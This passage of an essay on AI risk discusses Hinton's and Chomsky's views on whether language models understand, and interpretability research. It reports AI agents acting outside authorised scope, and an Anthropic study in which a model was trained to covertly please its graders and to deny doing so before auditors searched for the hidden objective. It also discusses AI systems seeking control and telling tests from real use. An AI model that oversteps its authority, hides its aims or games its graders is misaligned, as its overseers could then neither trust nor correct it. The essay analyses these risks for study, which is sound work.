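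The argument may even support the case for AI risk. *Your Book Review* (2023), an essay on the book by a reader of the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, suggests that complexity might rule out *alignment* (making an AI system's aims match what people want) rather than AI itself. People often build things they don't understand, but nobody can formally guarantee the safety of a system that is too complex to predict.

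Landgrebe and Smith's statistical argument supports this suggestion. A safety test is also a sample from a distribution. If a system behaves well in 10,000 tests, that doesn't guarantee it will keep behaving well if the world changes or if it can tell a test from real use. Someone who accepts their claim about changing distributions but not their impossibility proof should be more worried after reading the book, because it weakens our reasons to trust the tests.

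### Hinton's reasons for alarm

Geoffrey Hinton, who thinks that language models understand what they write, reaches the opposite conclusion to Landgrebe and Smith. The University of Oxford's *Romanes Lecture* (2024) reports that he used a public lecture there on 19 February 2024 to explain why he thinks AI understands and why he thinks it is dangerous. According to *Hinton on Chomsky* (2024), a collection of transcribed remarks, he told the audience that Chomsky had persuaded his followers that language isn't learned, and called this "just a completely crazy thing to say".

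This misstates the view of Chomsky, who told Mirfakhraie that three factors shape language acquisition: innate structure, external stimuli and laws of nature. Hinton has a better point when he compares Chomsky to someone who studies cars by asking why none has five wheels and neglects the engine, which stands for how language conveys meaning. Hinton thinks that Chomsky avoided that question and that language models provide the start of an answer.

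*Why the godfather of AI says skeptics are underestimating AI's abilities* (Buntz, 2024) reports Hinton's argument that language models understand. In 1985 he built a tiny network with about 1,000 adjustable weights and trained it on roughly 100 examples to predict the last word of a three-word string. It learned to represent each word as a set of features, and the features of the first two words interacted to predict those of the third. Large models do the same with far more words and layers, and Hinton says of this process, "that is understanding". He defines understanding by its mechanism, but a critic can accept his description of the mechanism and still refuse to call it understanding.

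His argument for danger begins with a difference between computers and brains, which Gardels, the editor-in-chief of *Noema*, summarises from the Romanes Lecture. A person's knowledge depends on the connections in one brain and dies with that brain. Many computers can run identical copies of a model, and each copy can learn from different data. The copies can then share what they learn by averaging the changes to every weight. Suppose a weight starts at 0.50 in two copies. One copy's data would raise it by 0.04, and the other's would lower it by 0.02. The average change is +0.01, so both copies set the weight to 0.51.

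People have to share knowledge through language, which is slow. Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), an unofficial summary of a January 2026 lecture by Hinton, reports his estimate that a sentence carries about 100 bits of information. A large model may have a trillion weights. Even at one bit per weight, passing them all on would take 10 billion sentences, or almost 1,600 years of non-stop talking at one sentence every five seconds.

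Hinton then argues that a system pursuing a goal will set itself smaller goals along the way, and that having more control helps with almost all of them. *"Godfather of AI" gives lecture on AI and its risks*, a report in the student newspaper Cherwell, says he warned that this would inevitably increase the power of AI. "Inevitably" is too strong. More control would be useful to most systems, but whether a given system seeks it depends on what its training rewarded and on whether it has learned to treat some methods as off limits. Hinton hopes that research can find a way to keep machines from wanting control. His claim that people probably couldn't stop a superintelligence that did want it is more plausible, because such a system would by definition be better at planning than they are.

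None of these steps uses the premise that models understand. Copies can share weights, and a system can find that control is useful, whether or not it understands anything. Hinton uses the premise mainly to remove a reason for complacency. According to its abstract, his MIT talk *Living with Alien Beings* was to speculate on why the public is not more scared. The abstract then turns to "the crazy idea that LLMs [large language models] are just stochastic parrots", a phrase critics use for programs that string words together without grasping their meaning. In *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), an interview for the Nobel Prize website, he said he hoped the prize would make him more credible when he says that the models "really do understand what they're saying".

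This may be an effective way to persuade people, since those who think of a chatbot as a parrot are unlikely to fear it. But it makes the warning seem to depend on a philosophical question that Hinton doesn't need to settle. A system that could plan, persuade and write software would be no less dangerous if he were wrong about understanding.

### Aims that nobody can read

Chomsky's complaint that language models predict without explaining resembles part of the third premise. To correct a system with the wrong aims, people first have to find out what its aims are, and nobody can simply read them from billions of parameters, as Norvig conceded about models in general. Safety researchers want to understand the machine, whereas Chomsky wants to understand the human mind and might learn nothing about it even from a perfectly transparent chatbot. But if he is right that engineers can keep improving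 a model's behaviour without gaining any insight, then models can become more capable without people getting better at checking their aims.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had acted outside the scope people had authorised. This shows that systems built on language models can take harmful actions nobody asked for, regardless of how much they understand. It doesn't show that the agents had lasting aims of their own, or that people will be unable to stop more capable ones. An agent may overstep because it misread an instruction, because its training rewarded finishing the task by any means, or because it was pursuing a different goal. These causes need different remedies, and it may be impossible to tell from the actions alone which one was responsible.

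*Interpretability* research tries to answer such questions by examining a network's internal workings. Boguraev and Mahowald's experiments on syntactic islands are an example from linguistics. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, studied how one of the company's models wrote a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it". Before starting the second line, the model activated an internal feature for "rabbit", and it ended the line with that word. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They had therefore found and changed a very small aim inside a language model. They reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

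An aim that nobody suspects is much harder to look for than a rhyme. Samuel Marks and colleagues, also mostly at Anthropic, tested this harder case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to do whatever it believed its automated graders preferred, even when those preferences were silly, such as putting chocolate in recipes that didn't need it, and not to admit that it was doing this. Four teams then tried to discover what was wrong. The three with access to the model's parameters and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

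This is encouraging because it shows that investigators can sometimes uncover an aim that a model conceals in conversation. But the successful teams knew from the start that there was something to find, and they got part of their evidence by searching the training data, so they did not read the aim from the parameters alone.
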